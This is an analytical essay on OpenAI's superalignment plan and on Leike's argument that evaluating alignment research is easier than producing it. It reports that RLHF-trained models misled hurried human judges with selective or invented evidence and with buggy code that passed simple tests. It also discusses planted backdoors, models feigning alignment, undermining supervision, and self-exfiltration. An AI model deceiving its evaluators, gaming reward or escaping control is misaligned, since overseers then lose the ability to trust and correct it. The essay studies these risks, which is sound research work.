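# The argument that evaluation is easier than generation in OpenAI's superalignment plan

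## Background: the supervision problem and OpenAI's plan

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system do what its designers or users intend. In 2022 and 2023 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, published a plan for solving it. Its researchers would build an AI system that does alignment research about as well as human experts and then judge its work, instead of working out for themselves how to control machines far more intelligent than people. The plan depends on a claim that Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, made repeatedly in those years, that evaluation is easier than generation. This means that judging whether a piece of work, such as a proof, a program or a research proposal, is good is easier than producing it. If the claim holds for alignment research, a few people can direct a very large amount of it. Otherwise, they have no reliable way to pick out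 the proposals that would work, and a bad one could shape the next, more powerful system.

In *What is the alignment problem?*, Leike (2022) distinguishes alignment from capability. A system is capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. When a customer service representative doesn't answer a question, they may not know the answer, which is a lack of capability, or their employer may have told them to withhold it, which is a lack of alignment. The caller often cannot tell which. The same difficulty arises with AI, because showing that a system is misaligned requires showing that it could have done better.

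### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, first learn to predict how a text continues. Predicting text is not the same as doing what a user asks, and early models often made up facts, produced abusive text or ignored instructions. OpenAI's main remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied to the company's model GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers, and they trained GPT-3 to imitate these. From there RLHF has three steps:

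1. The model produces several outputs for the same prompt.
2. Contractors rank the outputs, and the researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer.
3. The researchers train the language model further, so that it produces outputs to which the reward model gives high scores.

The reward model scores outputs during training because paying contractors to score every one would be too expensive. Contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of an original GPT-3 of the same size in about 85 per cent of comparisons. They even preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original with 175 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), the process used less than 2 per cent of the computing that went into GPT-3's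 original training, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback.

However, RLHF can only be as good as the ratings it trains on. Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, who wrote the OpenAI post, called this a "fundamental limitation" because RLHF assumes that people can accurately evaluate what the AI system does. In 2022 they mostly could, since few of the tasks that OpenAI's customers set were hard to judge. Finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper is much harder, and a model trained on approval may learn to produce what its evaluators like to hear. Leike (2023), in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, drew the problem as a graph. As AI progresses, the difficulty of the tasks that AI systems can attempt rises, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays the same. He expected RLHF to start failing around the point where the first exceeds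 the second.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) later measured such a failure in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguished between whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and the score it earns in training. Training raises the score directly. If the raters have a weakness, such as a liking for long or confident answers, the reward model learns it from their ratings, and further training can then raise approval without raising correctness.

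The researchers trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, the other to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. With a reward model trained on the public's general preferences between chatbots, approval of the answers rose by 9.4 percentage points; approval of the programs rose by 14.3 points. Correctness barely changed in either case. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that readers accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent, and the equivalent share for programs rose by 18.3 points. After training, the question-answering model supported wrong answers with selective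 or invented evidence, and the programming model wrote less readable code that passed the evaluators' simple tests but still contained errors.

The models were small and the evaluators were hurried; someone with a day to spend on one program would have caught more errors. The training signal for programming was also crude. The researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest available tests, because their evaluators tended to write only two or three simple tests themselves. Even so, the tasks were far easier to judge than alignment research, and the rise in approval would have looked like progress if the researchers hadn't had correct answers to compare against.

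### Scalable oversight

Researchers call the effort to get past this limit scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions. Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as the problem of using limited human oversight effectively in training AI models. Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The 2016 definition concerns a shortage of human time, while the 2022 definition adds a shortage of human ability, which more time may not fix.

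In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike defined scalable oversight as a portfolio of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult work. His usual example was a language model that writes an entire codebase. A person who reads the code without help will miss bugs. If a second model points to a particular line and gives an input that makes the program go wrong, the person only has to check that one claim.

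These methods have mostly stayed in the laboratory. *Comprehension Audits* reports progress in limited settings but no documented use of scalable oversight protocols in production at a leading AI company as of October 2026. Companies publish little about how they train their models, so the lack of documentation is weak evidence that they don't use these protocols. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes current training as still often relying on RLHF, or on a variant in which an AI system supplies the ratings. It notes that human ratings are expensive and that machine ratings can be brittle or open to exploitation.

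### The plan in four texts, 2022–2023

Leike set out the plan on 29 March 2022 in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a post on his personal blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. A minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Leike thought people might be unable to solve alignment once and for all, so he proposed the smaller goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research, which would then help people align more capable systems. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because machines work faster and can try many things at once. He also wrote that evaluation is "often" easier than generation, and that he found it a lot easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with a good one. He asked readers to imagine the best of 100 ideas from a future language model,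 and then the best of a million.

The proposal depended on evaluation from the start, because a million ideas are useful only to someone who can find the best one. Leike's team had more projects than researchers to pursue them, and he hoped automation would get around this shortage by letting an organisation turn computing power into alignment research. The main drawback he saw was that a system able to do alignment research might be close to one that speeds up AI development in general, and by more. He answered that machine learning research would probably be automated anyway.

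The idea became OpenAI's public position on 24 August 2022. *Our approach to alignment research*, by Leike, Schulman and Wu, named three pillars: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to assist human evaluation, and training them to do alignment research. The first, RLHF, was already in use for the models that OpenAI sold. AI assistance was meant to help people rate work they could not judge alone, and those ratings would supply the training signal for an automated researcher. Leike, Schulman and Wu believed that "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it", especially with assistance, and they expected human researchers to spend a growing share of their effort reviewing AI output.

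Their "main direction" for this assistance was recursive reward modeling, in which people train AI assistants to help them judge other AI systems. They also named debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, and iterated amplification, a related scheme. Their existing prototypes included a model that summarized chapters, so that a person who had not read a book could judge a summary of the whole, and others that supplied quotations and links for checking facts or wrote critical comments on a text. They argued that the automated researcher could be a fairly narrow system. It would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields and would not need unrestricted internet access, and a language model would start with a good deal of knowledge about human values from its training text.

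The three authors listed five limitations of their own:

- The plan gave too little weight to robustness (reliable behaviour under unusual or hostile conditions) and to interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and OpenAI was underinvesting in both.
- AI assistance in evaluation could amplify subtle biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant.
- Lessons from present models might not carry over if AI development took a sudden turn.
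- The hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with the training signal.
- The least capable system that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous without proper alignment, in which case the help would come too late.

They did not list the possibility that alignment research is hard to evaluate even with assistance. The warning about flawed assistants comes closest.

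Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, defended the plan on 5 December and gave five reasons for optimism. First, language models had turned out easier to align than the game-playing agents that researchers had once expected to lead to advanced AI, and early experiments had gone well. Second, the goal was modest, since people needed to align only a system that could make more progress on alignment than they could. Third, evaluation was easier than generation, which he now called "a very general principle" and said was the basis of recursive reward modeling and, to some extent, of debate. Fourth, OpenAI could measure its progress and improve step by step. Fifth, language models would become smart enough to do the work. He cautioned that the early experiments had not tested the real problem, because AI systems were not yet smarter than people. The rest of the post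 answers objections, such as the claims that an automated alignment researcher would be too dangerous to run and that a model might pursue the right goal in training and a different one afterwards.

Some critics doubted that a model trained on tasks people can check would keep behaving well on tasks they cannot. Leike replied that he agreed and wanted to rely on such generalisation as little as possible, since people who stop evaluating are "flying blind".

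Seven months later, on 5 July 2023, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, announced a new team to carry out the plan. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) sets the goal of solving, within four years, the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The team would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would then run on vast amounts of computing power. Over the four years, the company pledged to spend 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured to date" on the effort, a pledge that did not cover later purchases. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the work, that the team never received this allocation. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

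Leike and Sutskever described three steps towards aligning the first automated researcher. First, OpenAI would develop a training method that scales, using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems and studying how models generalise from tasks that people can supervise to tasks they cannot. Second, it would validate the resulting model by automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings. Third, it would test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that its methods detected them. Robustness and interpretability, which OpenAI had conceded in its August 2022 post were neglected, now made up the second step. Generalisation, which Leike had wanted to rely on as little as possible, was now a research target alongside AI-assisted evaluation.

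OpenAI qualifies the announcement in three footnotes. It says it chose the term "superintelligence" over "artificial general intelligence" to aim at a much higher level of capability. It also warns that assumptions besides human supervision could break down, such as the assumption that models cannot detect and undermine supervision during training. Finally, it says a solution must include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community, so people outside OpenAI would also have to evaluate the result, on a question where researchers disagree widely.

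Leike and Sutskever did not state in the announcement that evaluation is easier than generation. They wrote that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and relied on AI-assisted evaluation to provide the training signal for tasks that are hard to judge. Leike still held this view about evaluation three weeks later. Filan asked him how OpenAI could get a training signal for good alignment research when researchers did not agree on what that was. Leike took the disagreement as evidence that the problem is hard and the field immature. He then said that alignment research is "fundamentally easier" to evaluate than to do, though still not easy to evaluate.

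## The argument, premise by premise

Leike's claim about evaluation is one step in a longer argument. Even if people can judge alignment research more easily than they can do it, the plan fails if no AI system produces research worth judging, or if a system able to produce it is too dangerous to run. Leike made the argument in prose and in conversation, and his texts and interviews from 2022 and 2023 support this reconstruction:

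1. An AI system can generate useful alignment research, at least as some of its output.
2. People with AI help can evaluate that research more easily than they can produce it.
3. Their evaluations are good enough to pick out the best output and to train the system.
4. A system trained this way is safe enough to run.
5. It arrives early enough to help align the more capable systems that follow.

If all five hold, people can hand over most alignment research to AI and use the results to align the next system. In a summer 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Leike said that he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than people and thought nobody else did. He wanted to solve the problem of aligning the next generation, which he called GPT-N+1. He argued that if people can do that, an AI system as capable as they are can do it too, and the process can repeat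 until it reaches superintelligence.

The premises therefore have to hold at every step. If each step had a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that ten in a row succeed would be about 60 per cent. Leike hoped that tools for checking models would improve along the way, which would raise the odds of success at later steps, though later systems would also be harder to check.

### Generating the research

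Leike expected language models to keep improving and saw nothing special about human thinking that would stop them from matching it. Much alignment work also suits them, because researchers can write its inputs and outputs as text. But the direct evidence in 2023 was poor. His team had trained GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, on alignment material and asked it for help with their research, and he told Wiblin that it "just wasn't that useful". He saw this as a matter of timing, because if models stayed too weak to help, dangerous ones would also be further off and his team would have longer to work.

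In his interview with Filan, Leike divided the work into two kinds. One is ordinary machine learning engineering, such as writing an experiment, running it and reading the results. The other is deciding what is worth doing, such as which experiments would improve scalable oversight, or what should follow a paper the team has just finished. He expected AI companies to automate the engineering whatever his team did, and saw his own job as automating the decisions. The decisions are also harder to judge, because a badly chosen research direction can look reasonable for years, whereas a program that crashes is obviously faulty.

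He wanted the system to take over 99 or even 99.9 per cent of tasks, because the tasks left to people limit output. If people still do 1 per cent of the work, measured in time, output can grow at most a hundredfold. Evaluation is one of the tasks left to people, so the less time it takes, the more output can grow.

### Three meanings of "easier"

The claim that evaluation is easier than generation can mean that judging a proposal takes fewer hours than writing one. It can also mean that judging requires less skill, so that someone who could not have written the proposal can still judge it, or that judging is more reliable, so that judges make mistakes less often than authors do.

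In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike imagined a reviewer who suspects that an AI system has hidden something malicious in a program and who therefore cannot run it to see what happens. Reading the program once takes little time, but Leike conceded that making sure it contains no hidden flaw may take longer than writing a new one from scratch. He cited Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no general method can determine, for every program, how it will behave.

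Most of Leike's examples from other fields, such as sport and consumer goods, are about the time or skill that evaluation takes. The plan also depends on evaluation being reliable, because people will build on the proposals they accept.

Even if evaluation is much easier than generation, there can be too much research for people to evaluate. Leike told Filan that a very rapid improvement in AI was reasonably likely, and that keeping up might require automated researchers to do thousands of years' worth of work every week. Suppose that evaluating a piece of research takes a hundredth of the time a person would need to produce it. A thousand years of research a week would then require ten years of reviewing a week, or about 520 full-time reviewers. Leike's team had about 20 people, and he did not expect it to pass 100 within the four years. At that scale AI systems have to do most of the evaluation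 too, and people can only check a sample of the results and decide which AI evaluators to trust. Wiblin raised the same worry when he asked whether a ratio of a million AI staff to one person would leave people out of touch. Leike answered that his team had set out to solve the problem of working out which output was good and which results people should look at.

### A strong claim and a weak one

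Leike distinguished two versions of the evaluation claim in 2022. In the strong version, people without AI help can tell all the good alignment proposals from the bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. If that were true, RLHF would in principle be enough to train the first automated researcher. Leike thought the strong version was unlikely to be true, although he did not rule it out for the first systems able to do useful alignment research.

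He defended the weak version, which is that with the same AI assistance, people are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. In December 2022 he described this as an advantage that assisted people have over "similarly smart AI generators". This version can hold even when the generator is better than any unaided judge, because the judge's assistants improve along with it.

However, the weak version only compares two abilities, and assisted people could evaluate better than they generate while still accepting many bad proposals. The plan depends on a claim somewhere between the two versions. Assisted people may miss good proposals and sometimes accept a bad one, but bad ones must be rare among the proposals people act on.

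Leike named conditions under which even the weak version might fail. A proposal designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than an honest one. He gave the example of a malicious AI system that plants a hidden weakness in a model purely by controlling the random numbers used in training. An evaluator who doesn't know this is possible will read the training code and find nothing wrong. He also told Wiblin that people are not very good at evaluating scientific research unless they have a lot of time, and that fake research has sometimes gone undetected for decades.

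He also argued for the weak version without relying on examples from other fields. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, people who solved alignment on their own could not convince anybody else that the solution worked, and every AI developer would have to find one independently. So people who doubt the claim should be just as pessimistic about alignment research done by humans as about research done by AI.

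Critics answered that the two cases differ. A human researcher's proposal may contain honest mistakes, but readers usually have some reason to think the author was trying to get it right. They rely on this without noticing, and they cannot assume it about a system whose training rewarded it for winning their approval. This reply weakens Leike's argument but doesn't refute it, because people can sometimes judge proposals from human researchers they don't know or trust.

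### Precision and recall

Leike also said in 2022 that, for this purpose, precision (the share of accepted proposals that are good) matters much more than recall (the share of good proposals that the judge accepts). He reasoned that computing power can make up for poor recall, because the model can produce more proposals if the judge overlooks most of the good ones.

Suppose a model writes a million alignment proposals and one in 1,000 is good. Then 1,000 are good and 999,000 are bad.

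| Good proposals the judge accepts | Bad proposals the judge accepts | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 800 | 9,990 | about 7% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 800 | about 100 | about 89% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 80 | 999 | about 7% |

A judge who wrongly accepts only 1 per cent of bad proposals still ends up with accepted proposals that are about 93 per cent bad, because bad proposals far outnumber good ones. Cutting that error rate to 0.01 per cent raises precision, the share of accepted proposals that are good, from about 7 per cent to about 89 per cent. In the last row, the first judge accepts a tenth as many good proposals and a tenth as many bad ones. Precision stays the same, but the model has to write ten times as many proposals for the judge to find as many good ones.

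Precision depends on the ratio between the two acceptance rates, which is 80 to 1 in the first and last rows and 8,000 to 1 in the middle row. When one proposal in 1,000 is good, the ratio must reach 999 to 1 for half of the accepted proposals to be good. Leike's best-of-a-million idea has the same problem, because generating more proposals adds good and bad ones in the same proportion.

A better generator would make the judge's task easier. If one proposal in ten were good, the judge in the first row would reach a precision of about 90 per cent. Adding a second, similar judge would also help, even without a better generator. If the two made errors independently and people kept only the proposals both accepted, precision would rise to about 86 per cent. But two reviewers with the same training often miss the same flaw, and an AI assistant trained on their ratings may miss it too. Much of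 the value of AI help therefore depends on whether the assistants make different mistakes from the people they assist.

Leike's point about recall has a limit too. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* he wrote that people should mistrust the model's work and discard whatever they cannot rigorously evaluate. This protects precision, and if the judge discards good proposals more or less at random, generating more samples will make up for the lost recall. But if nobody can rigorously evaluate the proposals that would solve the problem, the judge will discard all of them, and more computing power will not help.

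How much precision is enough depends on what people do with the accepted proposals. Even in the best row of the table, one accepted proposal in nine is bad. Leike acknowledged that automated alignment research needs closer scrutiny than other work, because its results would influence how people build the next generation of AI, which gives a misaligned system an opportunity to gain power. He told Wiblin that his team would look at all the results, publish them and ask others what they thought, rather than press a button and follow the answer. These later checks can catch a bad proposal that the first judge accepted, if the later reviewers don't have the same blind spots.

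### From choosing proposals to training the system

People can use their judgements to choose among a model's outputs or to train the model. Training requires more reliable judgements. If people only choose, bad proposals they fail to recognise get through as often as the model happens to write them. If the model also trains on their choices, it learns to write more of whatever gets through, as it did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

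Leike's main safeguard was to keep the methods used to train the system, such as AI-assisted rating, separate from those used only to measure how well the training had worked. He told Wiblin that this was like ordinary machine learning, where researchers never train a model on its test data. For example, researchers might search a model's inner workings for signs of deception. If they found any, he thought, they should not simply train the model until the signs disappeared, because that would probably make the search method useless.

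He also had to explain how to train a system on research that takes years to pay off. He told Filan that people would give it small, well-defined tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, and combine the results with a general recipe. OpenAI had already found that a model learned mathematics better when people rated each step of its reasoning than when it trained only on whether the final answer was right.

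Filan saw a conflict with the aim of automating 99.9 per cent of the work, since choosing the next experiment well requires some view of the whole problem. Leike replied that the instructions could state the broader goals, and that training would still not have to wait for a project to finish. A person would judge right away whether a suggested direction looked better than the ones they could have thought of. The training signal for the hardest research decisions would therefore be a person's immediate impression of a plan, before any result could confirm it.

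Leike accepted that a system trained this way might be less capable than one trained on final results, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. A chatbot with a high alignment tax would lose customers to its competitors, but the automated researcher would only have to be useful to his team.

### Whether such a system is safe to run

A system that could solve alignment would have to plan, come up with ideas that people have not had, and understand in detail how an AI might deceive its makers. Filan suggested to Leike that this combination might be dangerous in itself. He also asked what would be left for the automated researcher to solve once people had aligned it. Leike answered that aligning a far more intelligent and more general system would bring many new problems, and that the automated researcher would start by aligning its own successor better.

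The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, makes a more radical version of the objection. As Leike described it, MIRI's researchers believe that good alignment work requires consequentialist reasoning, which means building a model of the world and planning ways to reach a goal. On this view, the skill is so general that a system that has it for research has it for everything else. A system without it would not understand how a power-seeking AI behaves and would miss important parts of the problem.

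Leike replied that a much weaker system could clearly help with the kind of research his team did, and that his team could demonstrate this with fairly mundane models. His example was a theorem prover, which takes a mathematical statement and returns a proof or a counterexample. A simple program can check every proof, so nobody has to trust the prover. Critics agreed that this would be safe and useful, but pointed out that a theorem prover can only prove what somebody has already stated formally. Finding the right thing to prove is a large part of the work in alignment. A system that proposes new problems or whole research agendas would be more helpful, but no simple program can check its output.

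He also proposed limits beyond restricting the system's internet access. It would not need a lasting memory, goals of its own or the ability to run arbitrary code, and his team could even remove some of its knowledge of subjects such as biology. He admitted that these measures would not hold back a very intelligent system that wanted to escape, though they would add some safety margin for a while. The restriction on code also fits poorly with what he told Filan seven months later, because a system that does 99.9 per cent of alignment research has to run a great deal of code for machine learning experiments.

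Another dispute was about whether language models would have goals of their own. Leike argued that they learn by predicting the next word, which does not force them to pursue long-term aims. Filan objected that the people who write the training text do have such aims, and that a model which predicts them well might learn to pursue long-term aims too. Leike thought this was possible but would come late, because training finds simple patterns first and a person pursuing a long-term goal is complicated to model. Critics of the plan were less concerned with what models do by default than with companies' strong commercial reasons to turn them into agents that act on their own, since agents are more useful.

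Leike saw the question as ultimately an empirical one about which abilities appear first. He wanted to measure how well models could lie, manipulate people or copy themselves out of the company's computers (self-exfiltration), and compare this with how much they helped with alignment research. Wiblin asked what would happen if escaping turned out to be easier than aligning AI. Leike said ordinary security could make escape harder up to a point, after which people would have to show that the system did not want to escape. He was optimistic that models would do a lot of useful work before they reached that stage. In 2023 he could point out that GPT-4 was unable to escape, but it was also of little use for alignment research, so it was no evidence about which abilities would appear first.

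Under this plan, people have to evaluate both the research and the system that produces it. The claim that evaluation is easier than generation is about the research. If people could evaluate research perfectly, the system's motives would matter much less, since they would catch anything harmful. Leike's team worried about motives because the evaluation would be imperfect. He told Wiblin that a system that really wants to help and one that is only pretending "look exactly the same when we're looking". He worried more about finding out how aligned a system is than about making it more aligned, because he did not think anybody would want to deploy a system they knew was misaligned.

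He told Filan that he was frightened of a situation in which most people at a company think a new system is probably fine, a few experts are still worried, and every week of delay costs a great deal of money. The experts run more tests, but the results are inconclusive, and the pressure to release the system grows.

### Whether the help comes in time

Most of what Leike's team did from day to day was normal machine learning research. A system that could automate it could also work on making AI more capable, and very rapid progress might be under way before the system had done much for alignment. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* Leike repeated his answer from March 2022, that AI would take over machine learning research anyway, and added three more:

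- Automation would let a company move effort from capability to alignment by reassigning computers. He thought it easier to ask for more computing power than to ask colleagues to stop work they were excited about.
- Alignment research was still sorting out its basic concepts, so help with choosing the right problems would benefit it more than it would benefit machine learning in general. He added that he would be least willing to entrust this part of the work to a model whose alignment was in doubt.
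- Progress in AI had come mostly from computing power. The computing used had doubled about every 3.4 months, while efficiency, which depends more on research, had doubled every 16 months. He gave this argument little weight, because the trend might not last.

Wiblin thought many people had read the Superalignment announcement as a plan to train an excellent machine learning researcher. Leike said his team's job was instead to make such a system trustworthy enough to use for alignment once it existed. He also told Filan that training a large new model takes months, during which people could keep using the existing one for alignment.

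Leike gave Filan another reason to expect automation to help alignment more than capability research. Far fewer people work on alignment, so if automation benefits both groups equally, the smaller one gains more. This depends on what "equally" means. If automation makes 30 alignment researchers and 300 capability researchers ten times as productive, they do the work of 300 and 3,000 people, and alignment is as far behind as before. If each group instead receives 10,000 automated researchers, they are almost equal in size. Leike's argument works only in the second case, where a company deliberately gives alignment about as much computing power as capability research. OpenAI pledged only 20 per cent, and Fortune reported that the team did not receive even that.

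Critics thought that automation would favour capability research over alignment. Capability results are easier to measure, because they show up in test scores, and they earn money that pays for more computers. Much capability research also consists of running many experiments quickly, which suits machines, while alignment may lack new ideas about what the problem is. Critics conceded that alignment, as the more neglected field, might have more easy discoveries left.

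Leike compared evaluating alignment research with producing it. For timing, it matters more how evaluating alignment research compares with evaluating capability research. If capability research is easier to evaluate, and AI systems learn fastest where people can give them a clear signal, then capability research will be automated first, even if Leike was right that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce.

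Critics accepted several parts of the plan. They agreed that an AI research assistant was a more realistic goal than a complete solution, and that evaluation is generally easier than generation for at least some alignment research. Their main worry was how companies would behave once they had such an assistant:

- Competition would push each company to use the assistant for capability research, and the most cautious would risk falling behind.
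- Alignment itself would supply a justification for going faster. If a model doubles the speed of alignment research, its developers can argue that a slightly larger one would multiply it by ten, and nothing in the plan tells them when to stop.
- If capabilities jump suddenly, a method that aligns one system may fail completely on the next, and people will have no chance to learn from small failures.
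- The measurements that Leike proposed, such as how much models help people to find flaws, might reveal little about a system that understands its situation and has a reason to deceive.

Leike had conceded parts of this. OpenAI's August 2022 post had warned about sudden changes in AI development. When Wiblin asked Leike for the best argument against his approach, he began with the possibility that automated alignment research would come too late. He said his team would probably do the same things in that case, because any progress would let people align somewhat more capable systems and so raise the capability level at which the first catastrophic failure could happen.

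He had less to say about how a company should decide whether to build the next system. If capabilities got far ahead of alignment, he told Wiblin, his team would have to be honest about it and show all its evidence. The leading companies would then have to work together to put more resources into alignment or slow down. At OpenAI, the board of the non-profit parent made the final decision on deployment. He also said that governments would have to get involved, and suggested an international agency like the one for atomic energy.

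He remained confident despite all this. He told Filan that he put the chance that some version of the plan would align superintelligence at 85 per cent, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier. At the time, a play-money prediction market stood at 15 per cent on the harder question of whether OpenAI would succeed within four years.

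## Evidence from other fields that judging is easier than making

Leike's evidence that judging is easier than making comes mostly from outside AI. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* he gave examples from computer science, sport, consumer products, jobs and academic research. He cautioned that they don't prove anything about alignment research, though he thought they strongly suggested the claim holds there too. The features that make judging easy differ from field to field, and alignment research does not always have them.

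### Problems with answers that are quick to check

Computer science has a formal version of the claim. A problem is in the class P if the time a computer needs to solve it grows modestly with the problem's size, for example as the square of the size. It is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, however long it takes to find one. Suppose a formula links 100 statements, each true or false, and the task is to find a combination that makes the whole formula true. A computer can check any one combination almost instantly. But there are 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, about a million trillion trillion, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every such formula.

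Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P (P ≠ NP), although nobody has proved it. If they are right, some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Leike added that most of these problems are also easier to check than to solve in practice, including the search for mathematical proofs.

These are the best cases for his principle, because the check takes little time and no skill, and it is never wrong. However, a problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are quick to check. P ≠ NP would therefore mean that some problems with easy checks are hard to solve, but not that hard problems from elsewhere have easy checks. The checks also work in only one direction. A combination that works proves that the formula can be true, but when no combination works, nobody knows of a kind of short proof that would always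 show it. The claim that a program or a safety plan has no hidden flaw is also a negative claim, and an evaluator who has looked for flaws and found none has not proved it.

### Sport, products and jobs

Leike argued that a sport is only worth watching if it is easy enough to judge that most of the audience can see who is ahead, and hard enough to play that the best players stand out. Spectators can follow football from the scoreboard, and the strategy video game StarCraft from each player's units and economy. But his argument also implies that people keep the games that are easy to judge and drop the others. The rules of a game also define what counts as winning, so the final score cannot be wrong about who won. Judging a position before the game ends takes more skill, as Leike noted about chess.

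Consumer products have no official score, yet buyers judge many of them well. Comparing two smartphones is far easier than building a better one, even on vague qualities such as how pleasant a phone is to hold. Leike himself gave nutritional supplements as a counterexample. Many lack the benefits their makers claim, or contain less of the active ingredient than they should, and buyers cannot tell without expensive laboratory equipment. He observed that low-quality goods often flood lightly regulated markets where buyers cannot judge quality. Buyers judge phones well because most faults show up in ordinary use and do little harm. A flaw in an alignment method might show up only after a company has relied on it to control a dangerous system.

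Leike's argument about jobs is less direct. Employers spend much less effort appraising employees than the employees spend on their work. If appraisals carried no information, promotions and dismissals would be random, and companies that skipped appraisals would outcompete those that did them. He granted that appraisals are imperfect. The argument shows that a little evaluation is better than none, but it doesn't show how often employers promote the wrong person.

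He also gave cases where judging is harder than making. Writing your signature takes a second, but deciding whether a squiggle is your signature can be difficult. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog by scrambling it with a secret key, or hash it into a short string of characters from which the picture can't feasibly be recovered. Someone who sees only the result has no practical way to tell that it began as a picture of a dog, and cryptography depends on this gap. The person who encrypts the picture has information that the judge lacks, and an AI system that knows more than its evaluators would have a similar advantage. Deliberate deception is a further difficulty, and Leike noted that even Go programs that play better than any human have simple weaknesses that an opponent can exploit.

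### Peer review at NeurIPS

Academic research is the closest of Leike's fields to alignment research. He called it notoriously difficult to evaluate, but he found support for his principle at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviewers spend about three hours each on it. By these rough guesses, reviewing a paper takes about an eightieth of the time needed to write it. Yet two committees agreed 77 per cent of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94 per cent of the time on whether to give it an oral or "spotlight" presentation. Leike thought this "incredibly high" and compared it with OpenAI's paid raters, who agreed with each other 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

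His figures match the results of an experiment that the conference's organisers had described a year earlier in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, neither of which knew about the other. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent, and agreed on the other 77 per cent.

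Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated that two committees accepting papers at random, at the actual rate of 22.7 per cent, would agree on 64.9 per cent of them. Most of that agreement would come from both rejecting the same paper. The observed 77 per cent is about a third of the way from 64.9 per cent to perfect agreement. If OpenAI's raters were choosing between two outputs, they would agree half the time by chance, so 75 per cent agreement would be halfway from chance to perfect agreement. On this measure the committees did worse than the raters.

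| Outcome for the 882 papers | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 99 | about 46 |
| Only one accepted | 203 | about 310 |
| Both rejected | 580 | about 527 |

The committees agreed on twice as many acceptances as they would have by chance, so their reviews did carry information. But they agreed mostly on which papers to reject. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6 per cent of the time.

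The 94 per cent figure for oral and spotlight papers is much weaker evidence than it looks. One committee chose 29 papers for these honours and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees agreed on 94.6 per cent of all the papers because both left out nearly all of them, and random choices would have produced 94.1 per cent agreement. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that decisions would be considerably more arbitrary at a much more selective conference. This is a problem for Leike's idea of finding the best of a million proposals, which would require far more selective judging than any conference does.

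Some of the disagreement was harmless. When the organisers set aside papers that senior reviewers had marked as borderline, the rate of inconsistent decisions fell from 23 to 16 per cent. In a follow-up survey, 48 per cent of responses described the paper as one that could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed.

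The 2014 organisers had run the same experiment on a smaller scale, with similar results. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) estimated that half of the variation in the 2014 reviewers' scores came from personal opinion that other reviewers did not share. Higher scores did not go with more citations among the 414 accepted papers they analysed, but they did among the rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. Reviewers like these would be useful to Leike, because discarding weak proposals raises the share of good ones among the rest, but somebody would still have to choose among the proposals that looked good.

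Agreement between reviewers is also weak evidence that their judgments are correct. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting whichever papers had the most references. Leike claimed only that his principle held for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

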